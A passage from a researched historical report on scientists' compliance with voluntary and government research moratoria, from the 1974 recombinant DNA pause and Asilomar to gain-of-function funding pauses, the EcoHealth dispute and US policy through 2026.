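Some biologists complied with the moratorium without agreeing with it. The library mentions protests from many scientists but names none of them. Francis Black of Yale had objected to the cost of precautions as early as January 1973, at a smaller Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses. He argued that even five or ten deaths might be a small loss if the work helped to control cancer. In Europe, some biologists suspected the Americans' motives. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich. He had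 heard a colleague say that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop", in which they would exploit their early results while a moratorium kept everyone else from using the technique. Weissmann did not vouch for the accusation but said the idea was around.

Such suspicion can lead researchers to defect because they think their rivals already have. Consultation probably helped to prevent this. Two months before the letter appeared, Daniel Nathans, one of its signatories, described its recommendations to a European workshop in Ghent and met with general agreement. David Baltimore did the same at Cold Spring Harbor soon afterwards. Weissmann heard him there, and he and a Swedish colleague responded by asking the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) to consider safety rules and special laboratories for risky work. They evidently planned to do the research under restrictions and wanted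 the facilities for it. Britain set up its own expert committee the day after the letter appeared in *Science*, and EMBO later helped to pay for Europeans to attend Asilomar.

### Why restraint was cheap

Berg's committee had asked for very little. Its moratorium did not cover ordinary animal genes, which had the most obvious medical value. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria had copied it into RNA, the first step towards making a protein. In the spring of 1974, newspapers reported that such bacteria might one day make insulin for diabetics. Biologists could pursue that goal throughout the moratorium, after carefully weighing whether to do the experiments.

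The wait was also short. Asilomar ended seven months after the letter, and biologists knew from the start that a meeting would take place early in 1975. Postponing one type of experiment for several months would harm few careers.

The field was small, and people who controlled its materials had signed the letter. Cohen had the most useful plasmid, and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme that cut DNA into pieces with "sticky" ends. A biologist who wanted to break the moratorium in 1974 might well have had to ask a signatory for supplies. Suppliers had already learned that they could restrict access to their materials. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) describes how Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, asked his institute's director in November 1972 what to do about colleagues who wanted samples of his hybrid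 viruses. Senior staff agreed that he should limit distribution.

The moratorium was also easier for biologists to accept because they would be the first people harmed if the research proved dangerous. Many of the early researchers had trained in biochemistry and did not know the routine precautions microbiologists take to avoid infection. After the 1973 meeting, Berg's staff took tests for antibodies to SV40, and all of them showed signs of exposure, though none had fallen ill. Cook-Deegan contrasts this with fetal research, where the danger was not palpable to the investigators Congress was restricting.

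Stopping had put a laboratory at a greater disadvantage when it stopped alone. Yi argues that by stopping work with tumour viruses, Berg's group gave Cohen and Boyer the opportunity to clone genes first with other materials. Berg was quite upset to learn that his own student had helped them. When all laboratories defer the work, most of this disadvantage disappears, because those who stop have less reason to fear that others will overtake them. Researchers who are willing to stop anyway therefore have a selfish reason to want a moratorium.

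Fear of legislation probably mattered more under the guidelines than under the moratorium. Cook-Deegan judges that scientists held back at first because they worried about the hazard, and soon realized that a breach could destroy public faith and threaten the whole field.

### A patent application during the pause

Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter. Cohen had submitted the invention to the university's licensing office in June, and the legal deadline to apply was close.

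Applying for a patent did not break any term of the moratorium, but it looked bad. Yi reconstructs the events from letters and memos. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims as inventors, and Morrow wrote to Berg about it in January 1975. Two weeks before Asilomar, Stanford's licensing manager recorded a discussion of how scientists would see a university that sought a patent while telling everybody else to "go slow". Berg feared publicity would derail the safety talks. At Asilomar, Helling asked Cohen about the application, and Helling says Cohen refused to discuss it. Most researchers in the field did not learn of the application until later.

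The application does not show that the Americans were breaking their own moratorium, as talk of a closed shop had implied they were. But the charge would have been much easier to believe if the application had been widely known, and the moratorium may have held partly because so few people knew about it.

Stanford later defended the patent as a safety measure. In June 1976 Cohen told a symposium that the university would require industrial licensees to obey the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technique through licensing.

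### The insulin gene in San Francisco

Once the guidelines replaced the moratorium, breaking the rules became more tempting. Several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, sometimes working around the clock, while NIH's committee met only once a quarter. Axel Ullrich's use of an uncertified plasmid, pBR322, began as a misunderstanding in January 1977 but did not remain one. Cook-Deegan reprints a federal judge's account of what followed.

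When Ullrich heard that the committee had approved the plasmid, he told William Rutter, the department chairman, who agreed to the experiment without checking. On 4 February the researchers learned at a meeting that the NIH director had not certified the plasmid. They made no new clones after that, but they kept growing and examining the ones they had until at least 3 March. The university's biosafety committee later reported that there was no satisfactory explanation for this.

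In the middle of March Rutter called DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science. Rutter testified that he had meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. Within a week Rutter and Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory where Ullrich worked, exchanged registered letters saying that they would keep the purified DNA. At the trial they said they had destroyed the DNA too, but the judge did not believe them. Goodman was meanwhile talking to two companies, Eli Lilly and Boyer's new firm Genentech. His notes of a 15 March call to Genentech read, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

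NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. Three weeks later the group sent *Science* a paper stating that it had used pMB9 to clone the gene. Walter Gilbert, whose Harvard group had been racing to clone the same gene, later served as an expert witness. He compared the published sequences with the laboratory's records and testified that the data came from the forbidden experiment. In 1995 the judge accepted his conclusion and held the university's patent unenforceable. An appeals court reversed that holding in 1997 but agreed that the disputed claims were invalid for another reason.

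Quite a few people knew about the breach in the spring of 1977, including several researchers, two laboratory directors and Stetten at NIH, but none of them formally reported it. The chairman of the university's biosafety committee heard a rumour from a technician in May, but his committee never got the full story. The head of NIH's recombinant DNA office apparently found out on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade of *Science* telephoned to ask about it. The scientists then faced bad publicity and a Senate hearing, but no formal penalty.

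Politics helps explain their silence. Congress was considering several bills that March, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of a violation might have led to harsher and less flexible legislation. Scientists who feared such a law had good reason to obey the guidelines. Once somebody had broken them, the same fear gave everyone who knew a reason to keep quiet, possibly including officials who wanted the guidelines to survive.

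Support for the rules also seems to have been weaker among bench scientists than among the leaders. Boyer had signed the Berg letter, but Yi cites an observer in his laboratory who wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Competitors noticed the Californians' speed before they knew its cause. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations*, from October 1977, reported that scientists found the speed surprising and were questioning it, because a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. A city moratorium had also delayed work at Harvard, so the gap is a poor measure of how much the breach helped the Californians. Still, the case shows one way colleagues can detect a violation without an informer.

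### A missing form at Harvard

In December 1976, Harvard Medical School set up a committee to oversee recombinant DNA work. According to Sweetnam (1976), in *DNA for Love of Money*, the school did this to keep its federal grants, which supplied more than half its budget. An institution can comply for this reason without agreeing with the rule.

Charles Thomas, a professor there who had helped to write the guidelines, called them "excessively cautious", according to Takeshita's *Faculty, Students Advise NIH On New Gene Research Rules*. In late 1977 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, learned through a freedom-of-information request that NIH had no memorandum of agreement on file for his experiments. *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form* (Dahl, 1977) reported that he had missed a deadline of 15 November and that NIH withheld his money for recombinant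 DNA research.

The freeze lasted five months. It applied to recombinant work under a $112,000 grant, and NIH lifted it after finding "no evidence" that Thomas's laboratory practice had broken the guidelines, as Hays reported in *The Harvard Crimson*. By then Thomas had moved to California. He had misled Harvard's biosafety committee to hurry its approval of his laboratory, but Cook-Deegan regards the alleged violation as a bureaucratic tangle for which Thomas, Harvard and NIH shared responsibility.

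He also thinks that Thomas's outspokenness made him an attractive target. If so, the known cases partly reflect whom people chose to investigate. Thomas, an open critic who followed the safety rules, lost five months of work over a document, while the San Francisco group, whose leaders had stayed quiet, kept its grants.

### Martin Cline's patients

Cline's 1980 experiments were the only ones that official investigators judged a deliberate breach of the recombinant DNA guidelines. In May 1979, he and his UCLA colleagues asked the university's human-subjects committee to approve a gene treatment for inherited blood disorders. To avoid the separate biosafety committee, they proposed cutting the DNA into fragments so that it would no longer count as recombinant. Cook-Deegan points out that this change arguably made the treatment more dangerous and less likely to work.

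All four outside consultants called the experiment premature, but Cline went ahead before the committee had decided. On 10 July 1980 he treated a young woman in Israel who had thalassaemia, a severe inherited anaemia, and five days later he began treating a 16-year-old girl in Naples. He used intact recombinant DNA after promising the two patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not. UCLA's committee rejected the protocol the day after he finished in Naples.

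Rumours spread among blood researchers that summer. W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist who also hoped to attempt gene therapy, told John Fletcher, an NIH bioethicist, about them. Fletcher telephoned Cline, who denied everything. NIH wrote to UCLA in September, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* published the story on its front page. Cline lost his chairmanship and several grants, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to his applications for NIH money. Both patients did well for more than a decade because of other treatments.

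Colleagues were quicker to pass on what they had heard about Cline than about Ullrich. One likely reason is that Cline had broken a different kind of rule. Biologists disagreed about whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, but hardly any thought it acceptable to deceive a patient. Rivalry may also have helped spread the news about Cline, since Anderson had an interest in what others in the field were doing. Still, neither case became public until a reporter revealed it.

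### The city council and Congress

In the spring of 1976 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed it, among them Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, arranged public hearings, and that summer the city council stopped the work. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, but the Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* gives three months, with an extension of four.

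The council appointed a board of citizens that included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA. They heard 75 hours of testimony and concluded unanimously in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than NIH's, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts. The council agreed the next month.

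Historians have often treated this as the climax of the dispute. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, argues that they exaggerated its importance, partly because an oral-history project at nearby MIT had documented it so thoroughly. He thinks the events were less revolutionary than the legend, and the citizens' verdict suggests he is right. However, the council had shown scientists elsewhere that people outside the profession could halt research by law, regardless of who funded it.

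Congress seemed ready to do the same. Its members introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. Cook-Deegan gives several reasons, including the growing scientific consensus that accidental harm was unlikely, the first successes in cloning useful genes, and a spirited lobbying campaign by scientists. Harvard wanted a federal standard, largely because of its friction with Cambridge. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, thought scientists who disliked his advisory committee should consider what Congress had in mind, an argument for compliance that applied even to those who didn't believe in the hazard.

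### Companies, and the loosening of the rules

Genentech found a lawful way around the guidelines. Cloning natural human insulin DNA required a P4 laboratory, so in February 1977 Boyer approached chemists who could build a synthetic gene instead. The restrictions were strictest for unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, and a synthetic gene contained none. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, later said the controversy had influenced the change of plan. Genentech's scientists and their partners used a synthetic gene to make human insulin in bacteria in 1978. According to Yi, the rules affected who won the insulin race, because Boyer's competitors had stayed with natural DNA.

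In January 1980, NIH created a formal scheme for voluntary compliance by industry. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees, and some had sought NIH's approval before growing more than 10 litres of recombinant bacteria. In return, NIH would certify their new bacterial strains and protect their commercial secrets. Talbot, an NIH official, does not say how many companies stayed out, so the rate of compliance cannot be calculated from his figure.

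By then the rules were much less strict. In June 1977 a workshop of experts concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserted DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH's December 1978 revision lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some altogether. It also introduced a procedure for further changes, and NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the advisory committee, thinks the main fault of the 1976 version was that it lacked such a procedure. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he writes that proposals to revise the rules could look like violations of them.

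Scientists' support for the restrictions had changed with the evidence. By 1979 Singer, who had signed the first warning letter, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organisers of Asilomar wanted to turn the remaining rules into a voluntary code. NIH refused, but loosened the guidelines further. If it had kept the 1976 rules, biologists would have had to obey restrictions that some of the original sponsors no longer believed in. Walters estimates that the field was delayed by two or three years in total at most.

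### Who decided what the question was

Critics of Asilomar generally accept that the scientists kept their word, but object that a small group of researchers decided what the public should worry about. Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of gene splicing. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had taught Mertz, but did not. He wanted to talk about eugenics and who controlled the direction of research. One participant later regretted that the meeting had done "little or nothing" about the effect of commercial biotechnology on universities and society.

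On this view, scientists kept control of their field by reducing a political question to one of laboratory safety, which only they had the expertise to answer. The patent application supports the critics because it shows that commercial interests were already involved while participants at the conference discussed containment. A 1976 warning from the microbiologist Roy Curtiss also supports them. He said that the scientists who recommended the NIH guidelines might appear to have a vested interest because they did the experiments themselves.

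Walters concedes that the invitation list was narrow and the meeting only half public. He defends it mainly on the grounds that in 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the harm, and that scientists spoke up before anything had gone wrong. He compares this favourably with officials' reassurances about the blood supply in the early years of AIDS. In 1978 NIH also widened its advisory committee from a mainly scientific body to one of 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, ethics or public health. There was also an argument for leaving out weapons, since the Biological Weapons Convention already dealt with them. The convention came into force a month after Asilomar, and Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) mark the two events together in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

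The defence is a good answer to the charge that scientists were careless, but a weaker answer to Signer, because the later discovery that the bacteria were harmless is irrelevant to who should own the technique or decide how to use it.

Narrowing the question probably made the moratorium easier to keep. People who disagreed about eugenics, capitalism and the Vietnam War could agree to wait until they knew whether a bacterium was dangerous, which experiments could eventually establish. If the conference had required agreement about human genetic engineering before work resumed, the pause would have had no foreseeable end, and biologists would have had far less reason to wait.

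## What happened when virologists disagreed about gain-of-function limits?

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new ability or improves an existing one. This broad definition includes a lot of ordinary laboratory work, such as adapting a virus to infect mice so that researchers can test a drug on them. The argument has been about a small part of the field, in which the altered microbe might spread more easily among people or make them sicker. CIDRAP explains that researchers do this work to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and other countermeasures. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could recreate it from a published paper.

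Virologists have never agreed on which small part of their field gain-of-function rules cover. In 1974, a biologist could usually tell whether the Berg letter covered an experiment from the pieces of DNA it would join. But whether gain-of-function rules apply depends mostly on what an experiment is likely to produce, and the researcher may not know that until it is over.

### Sixty days that became a year

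In 2011 two groups reported that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 seldom infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, recommended that journals publish the two papers without their methods.

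On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in *Science* and *Nature* that for 60 days they would not try to make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals or experiment with strains that were already more transmissible. They could still study strains found in nature. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and others discuss it. A World Health Organization meeting in February recommended a longer pause, and the researchers kept to it until 23 January 2013, when 40 of them declared it over.

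Nobody has reported a violation of this pause, but like the recombinant DNA moratorium, it had no inspectors. Few laboratories had the high-containment rooms, strains and skills needed for the research, and most of their leaders had signed on to the pause.

The signatories also had something to gain at first, because two important papers were being held up and showing restraint could only help to get them published. The NSABB changed its mind in March, and both papers were in print by the end of June. The researchers then kept up the pause for another seven months, though they had originally promised only 60 days. This may have been sincere commitment, or prudence while their main funder was writing new rules. The letter that ended the pause gives some support to the second reading, because its signatories said that laboratories in the United States, or using American money abroad, should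 keep waiting until the American government had set its conditions. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reported that the government released two documents within weeks, on 21 February, with new policies for H5N1 and other dangerous agents.

Fouchier's conduct in the spring of 2012 shows that a researcher may treat a limit he chose differently from one imposed on him. When the Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*, he first said that he would submit it without one. He then applied under protest, received the licence and challenged the requirement in court. He complied with both the virologists' voluntary pause and the licence requirement, but he accepted only the authority behind the pause. This fits Herzog and Parson's finding that the virologists saw their own pause partly as a way to keep control.

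### The Cambridge Working Group and Scientists for Science

In the summer of 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that one of its labs had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers at NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. According to Scientific American, the CDC accidents revived the debate.

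On 14 July, 18 people who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published a statement as the Cambridge Working Group. They included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, the microbiologists David Relman and Richard Ebright, and the Nobel laureate Richard Roberts. They wrote that accidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories, and that an accident with a new, highly transmissible virus could start an outbreak nobody could control. They said researchers should curtail the creation of such viruses until there was a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks and benefits, and a comparison with safer methods. They suggested a modern version of the Asilomar process as a starting point.

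A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied within weeks. Its founders included the virologists Paul Duprex of Boston University and Vincent Racaniello of Columbia, and Fouchier and Kawaoka supported it. Its members were confident that scientists could study dangerous pathogens safely. They argued that governments had already spent heavily on secure laboratories and training, and that running those laboratories well would protect the public better than limiting the types of experiment. They also objected to the test their opponents proposed, arguing that nobody can accurately weigh the benefits of basic research in advance because its results are often unexpected and accumulate over years.

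The Cambridge group and Scientists for Science each eventually gathered well over a hundred signatures. Many members of the Cambridge group were epidemiologists, biosecurity specialists or microbiologists who did no gain-of-function experiments themselves, while Scientists for Science drew heavily on working virologists. Buy-in, as defined earlier, concerns the researchers a prohibition covers, so the 2014 restrictions had much less of it than the number of scientists in favour would suggest.

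The two sides also disagreed about the size of the risk. In May 2014, Lipsitch and Alison Galvani of Yale estimated that ten American high-containment laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one laboratory-acquired infection. The calculation is the same as for a lone defector. If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an infection each year, the chance of at least one in 100 laboratory-years is 1 − (0.998)^100, or about 18%. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, then estimated that a year of such work on flu in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. In reply, Fouchier estimated in 2015 that his own laboratory would cause such an accident less than once in 33 billion years.

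These estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Lipsitch and his colleagues used infection rates from laboratories that handled many different microbes, and Fouchier could fairly object that his laboratory had better equipment, vaccinated staff and plans for isolating anyone infected. But a figure as small as his requires assuming that these safeguards fail nearly independently. One badly trained worker, or one manager who hides an accident, can defeat several safeguards at once. Flu has also very probably escaped human control before. The H1N1 strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, and most researchers who have studied it suspect a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Neither estimate is reliable, but Fouchier's is harder to believe.

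The argument about unforeseeable benefits is better, because critics of basic research tend to count only the uses they can name. But research can also cause unforeseeable harms, and the Cambridge group was asking for a comparison with other ways of doing virology, which have unforeseen benefits too.

Two of the Cambridge group's founders, Imperiale and Casadevall, wrote in 2025 that debates about gain-of-function work still reflect the norms of Asilomar. But biologists in the 1970s largely settled their dispute with experiments, and gain-of-function researchers cannot do the same because nobody can ethically test whether a flu strain that spreads among ferrets also spreads among people.

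### A pause enforced through grants

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that it would stop new funding for certain studies of influenza and of SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that cause severe pneumonia. The pause applied to work that would make these viruses more harmful or increase "transmissibility among mammals by respiratory droplets" (NIH, quoted in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*). Officials asked researchers with existing grants or other funding to stop voluntarily. Lipsitch welcomed the decision. Kawaoka told a reporter by email that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about experiments under way, according to MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014).

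| | H5N1 pause | Federal funding pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed it | 39 flu researchers | The White House |
| Viruses | H5N1 flu | Influenza, SARS, MERS |
| Whom it bound | The signatories, in several countries | Projects with American federal money |
| Sanction | Loss of standing | Loss of funding |
| Planned length | 60 days | Until a review was complete |
| Actual length | One year | Three years and two months |

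The pause affected 21 NIH projects, and NIH eventually let ten of them continue. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Early exceptions included efforts to develop mice that could catch MERS. The disease was killing people in the Middle East, and ordinary mice were immune to it, so researchers had no convenient animal for testing treatments.

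NIH exempted almost half of the projects from its pause. This may have undermined the pause, but it is at least as likely that the first list was too broad. Someone had picked the projects by matching their descriptions to a definition, and officials then had to ask which ones resembled the flu experiments that had caused the alarm. Because NIH allowed exceptions, virologists who thought the rule should not apply to their own project could argue with the funder instead of evading the rule.

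No recipient openly defied the funding pause. High-containment work is expensive, and few virologists could have continued without the money, whether or not they agreed with the pause. It therefore stopped researchers who thought stopping was a mistake, which the signatories of the 2012 pause could not have done. It was weaker in another respect, because the 2012 pause applied to signatories in any country, whoever funded their work, while a foreign laboratory funded by its own government or a privately funded American company could lawfully ignore the funding pause. Nobody kept a count of such work, so its extent is unknown.

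A statute can cover privately funded research, and American microbiologists already worked under one. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the law on "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, to a man who used a forged letterhead to order plague bacteria by post in 1995. The American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members to comment on the draft rules, and officials included many of their suggestions in the final version. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the law from shipping these agents to possessing them. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had registered. Registration works because an inspector can check whether a freezer contains a listed bacterium. Checking whether an experiment might make a virus more transmissible is much harder, which may be one reason gain-of-function rules remained conditions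 of funding.

The pause was a genuine moratorium because it had a condition for ending and people assigned to meet it. A consulting firm prepared a risk assessment, and in May 2016 the NSABB concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. Herzog and Parson distinguish moratoria that buy time to assess a risk from those that mark a conflict of principle and those that help parties bargain. Officials had designed this one to assess a risk, but the assessment did not bring the two camps together. It was better suited to comparing the risks of different experiments than to determining how much risk was acceptable.

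### Three projects in four years

NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, and a review system replaced it. If a funding agency thought a proposal could reasonably be expected to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen, it sent the proposal to a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. The committee could recommend funding, changes or refusal.

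By 2021 the committee had examined three projects. It cleared Fouchier's and Kawaoka's flu work, a decision the public learned of from a reporter at *Science* in February 2019. Critics took the small number of reviews as proof that NIH was shielding researchers. It might also mean that few people proposed such experiments, or that applicants rewrote their plans to stay outside the definition, which would mean the rule had worked. Outsiders couldn't tell from the number alone, because they saw only the proposals that the funder had chosen to send. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified this weakness in January 2023. HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so agencies and researchers had to decide for themselves.

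Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the government's advisers were considering reviews for a wider range of pathogens. The old system focused on pathogens that killed a large share of the people they infected, and COVID-19 had shown how much harm a virus with a low fatality rate could do.

### The Wuhan subaward

The most bitter dispute over whether researchers had broken the funding pause concerned EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how diseases pass from animals to people. In 2014 NIH gave it a grant to study bat coronaviruses in China. Over five years, EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of the grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology as a subaward.

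In May 2016 NIH staff wrote to EcoHealth that some of the planned work, which involved hybrids of different bat coronaviruses, appeared to fall under the pause. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, replied that it did not. He argued that nobody had shown the starting virus could infect people, and that the hybrids would be more distantly related to the SARS virus. He also offered that the team would stop and tell NIH if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In July NIH agreed that the pause did not cover the work, and it made this safeguard a condition of the grant.

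In a later experiment, mice infected with a hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, told Congress in October 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this right away, as the grant required. EcoHealth answered that it had included the data in its April 2018 progress report and that the results did not show the kind of growth the safeguard referred to.

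The HHS inspector general reported in January 2023 that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively and that EcoHealth had submitted its fifth-year report almost two years late. NIH had also asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks, which EcoHealth could not supply. In 2023, HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth and Daszak for five years.

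Whether the experiments fell under the pause is still in dispute, and the inspector general did not rule on the science. Tabak was asked in May 2024 whether NIH had paid for gain-of-function research in Wuhan. He said that it had, in the sense of "the generic term", but that the regulated kind was different. In December 2024, the Republican majority of a House subcommittee concluded that NIH had funded gain-of-function research there. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Tabak was using a regulatory definition and the subcommittee a wider one.

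The evidence that the research breached the pause is weak. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to enhance a virus, and a surprising result does not show that it was unreasonable to expect no enhancement. The agency entitled to interpret the rule had also decided in writing that the work could proceed. The case that EcoHealth failed in its reporting duties is much stronger, because those duties did not depend on what anyone had expected the work to do. However, NIH had let EcoHealth draft the safeguard and had given little guidance on what kind of viral growth would trigger it. A researcher could therefore have misread the condition in good faith or used its vagueness as an excuse not to comply.

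None of this establishes how COVID-19 began. NIH said the viruses in the reported experiments were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it, but that statement covers only the viruses the institute reported. Knowing whether a laboratory followed the terms of its grant also does not show whether an accident there started a pandemic.

Another scope dispute followed in October 2022, when scientists at Boston University described a hybrid of two strains of the COVID virus. NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission, although the hybrid was less lethal than the original strain, as Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) notes. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, while the original strain killed 100% and the then-current omicron strain killed none. It had therefore lost function compared with the original strain and gained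 function compared with omicron. The university added that it had paid for the experiments itself and that its own biosafety committee and the city had approved them. Both sides can reasonably claim to be right when a rule does not name the strain for comparison or say how much federal support brings a project under it.

Disputes like these are hard to count as non-compliance. If researchers interpret a vague rule in their own favour and the funder agrees, they are recorded as fully compliant. The same conduct looks like a violation if the funder's successors interpret the rule more strictly. Virologists who disliked the limits seem to have contested them mostly by disputing what the rules covered. They had little reason to defy a rule openly when they could argue that it didn't apply to them.

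### One policy overtaken by the next

In May 2024 the White House published a policy meant to clear up some of this vagueness. It would have merged the rules on dual-use research (work that others could misuse as a weapon) with those on enhanced pandemic pathogens, and sent many more projects for review. It was still narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

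Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance, though he regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. COGR, an association of research universities, was more critical, writing that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review and places substantial new burdens on researchers and the staff who review their work. Although neither side got everything it wanted, neither was calling for the policy's repeal, and it was probably the closest they came to a shared rule.

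The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had spent a year preparing for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Three days later Schor (2025), in *EO for Improving Safety and Security of Biological Research*, told NIH's own scientists that the order superseded the agency's version of the 2024 policy. The replacement arrived in July 2026, more than ten months late.

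Supporters of tighter control did not reject the order. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health described Lipsitch's support as cautious and reported that several experts feared the order's vague wording would stop research with little risk and high potential benefit. This concern about scope soon became a practical problem.

In June 2025 NIH announced that it would end support for covered projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. The policy included unfunded collaborations, according to a University of Maine summary. NIH also told grant holders to review their own portfolios, which meant asking researchers to identify projects of their own that might lose funding.

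The next argument was within the funder, NIH. Staff at its infectious-disease institute listed projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they judged harmless. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said it was inappropriate for staff to have narrowed the list, and that a final decision on each project would come later. In 2016 officials at the same institute had used their own judgement to leave EcoHealth's work outside the pause, but nine years later their superiors did not let staff make that kind of decision.

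The suspensions fell heavily on tuberculosis research. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. Memoli had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so specialists do not usually consider it likely to cause a sudden pandemic. 虎嗅网 reported that some of the other projects studied the antibodies people make against pathogens and did not use the pathogens directly. The ASM led a letter of protest in July 2025. Its signatories accepted the need to manage biosafety risks but argued that existing reviews already covered the suspended work.

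### The rules in late 2026

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the July 2026 policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy lists seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatments, a changed host range and the revival of an extinct agent. It bars federal funding for work that aims to produce any of these outcomes, does produce one or carries a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. The policy applies to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied on lists of agents.

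Several provisions address weaknesses that the earlier disputes exposed. The definition includes work that achieves a listed outcome, so the duty to stop and report applies even to results that nobody could have predicted. A single independent body, whose members' names will be public, will review doubtful projects, so an agency can no longer settle the matter alone. Institutions that take federal life-science money must also report every year any covered work that others pay for. The federal funder would then learn of a case like Boston University's, though the reporting requirement would not by itself prohibit the work.

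A clause carried over from the 2025 executive order may affect peer reporting. It requires every grant recipient to confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over a false claim for payment and keep a share of the money recovered. A technician who knows that a laboratory head has made a false declaration might therefore have a financial reason to report it, even if the technician does not support the prohibition. The clause could also encourage lawsuits over honest disagreements about the prohibition's scope, which will be common because experts find the definition vague.

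Researchers' reactions have hardened since 2024. Lipsitch's judgement that the policy could prove either too permissive or too restrictive was relatively mild. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill" on infectious-disease research in general, according to SEJ. She also pointed out that researchers run experiments because they often cannot predict the results. Martonicz (2026) reported in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* that infectious-disease experts similarly feared that limits on carefully regulated work would weaken preparation for outbreaks.

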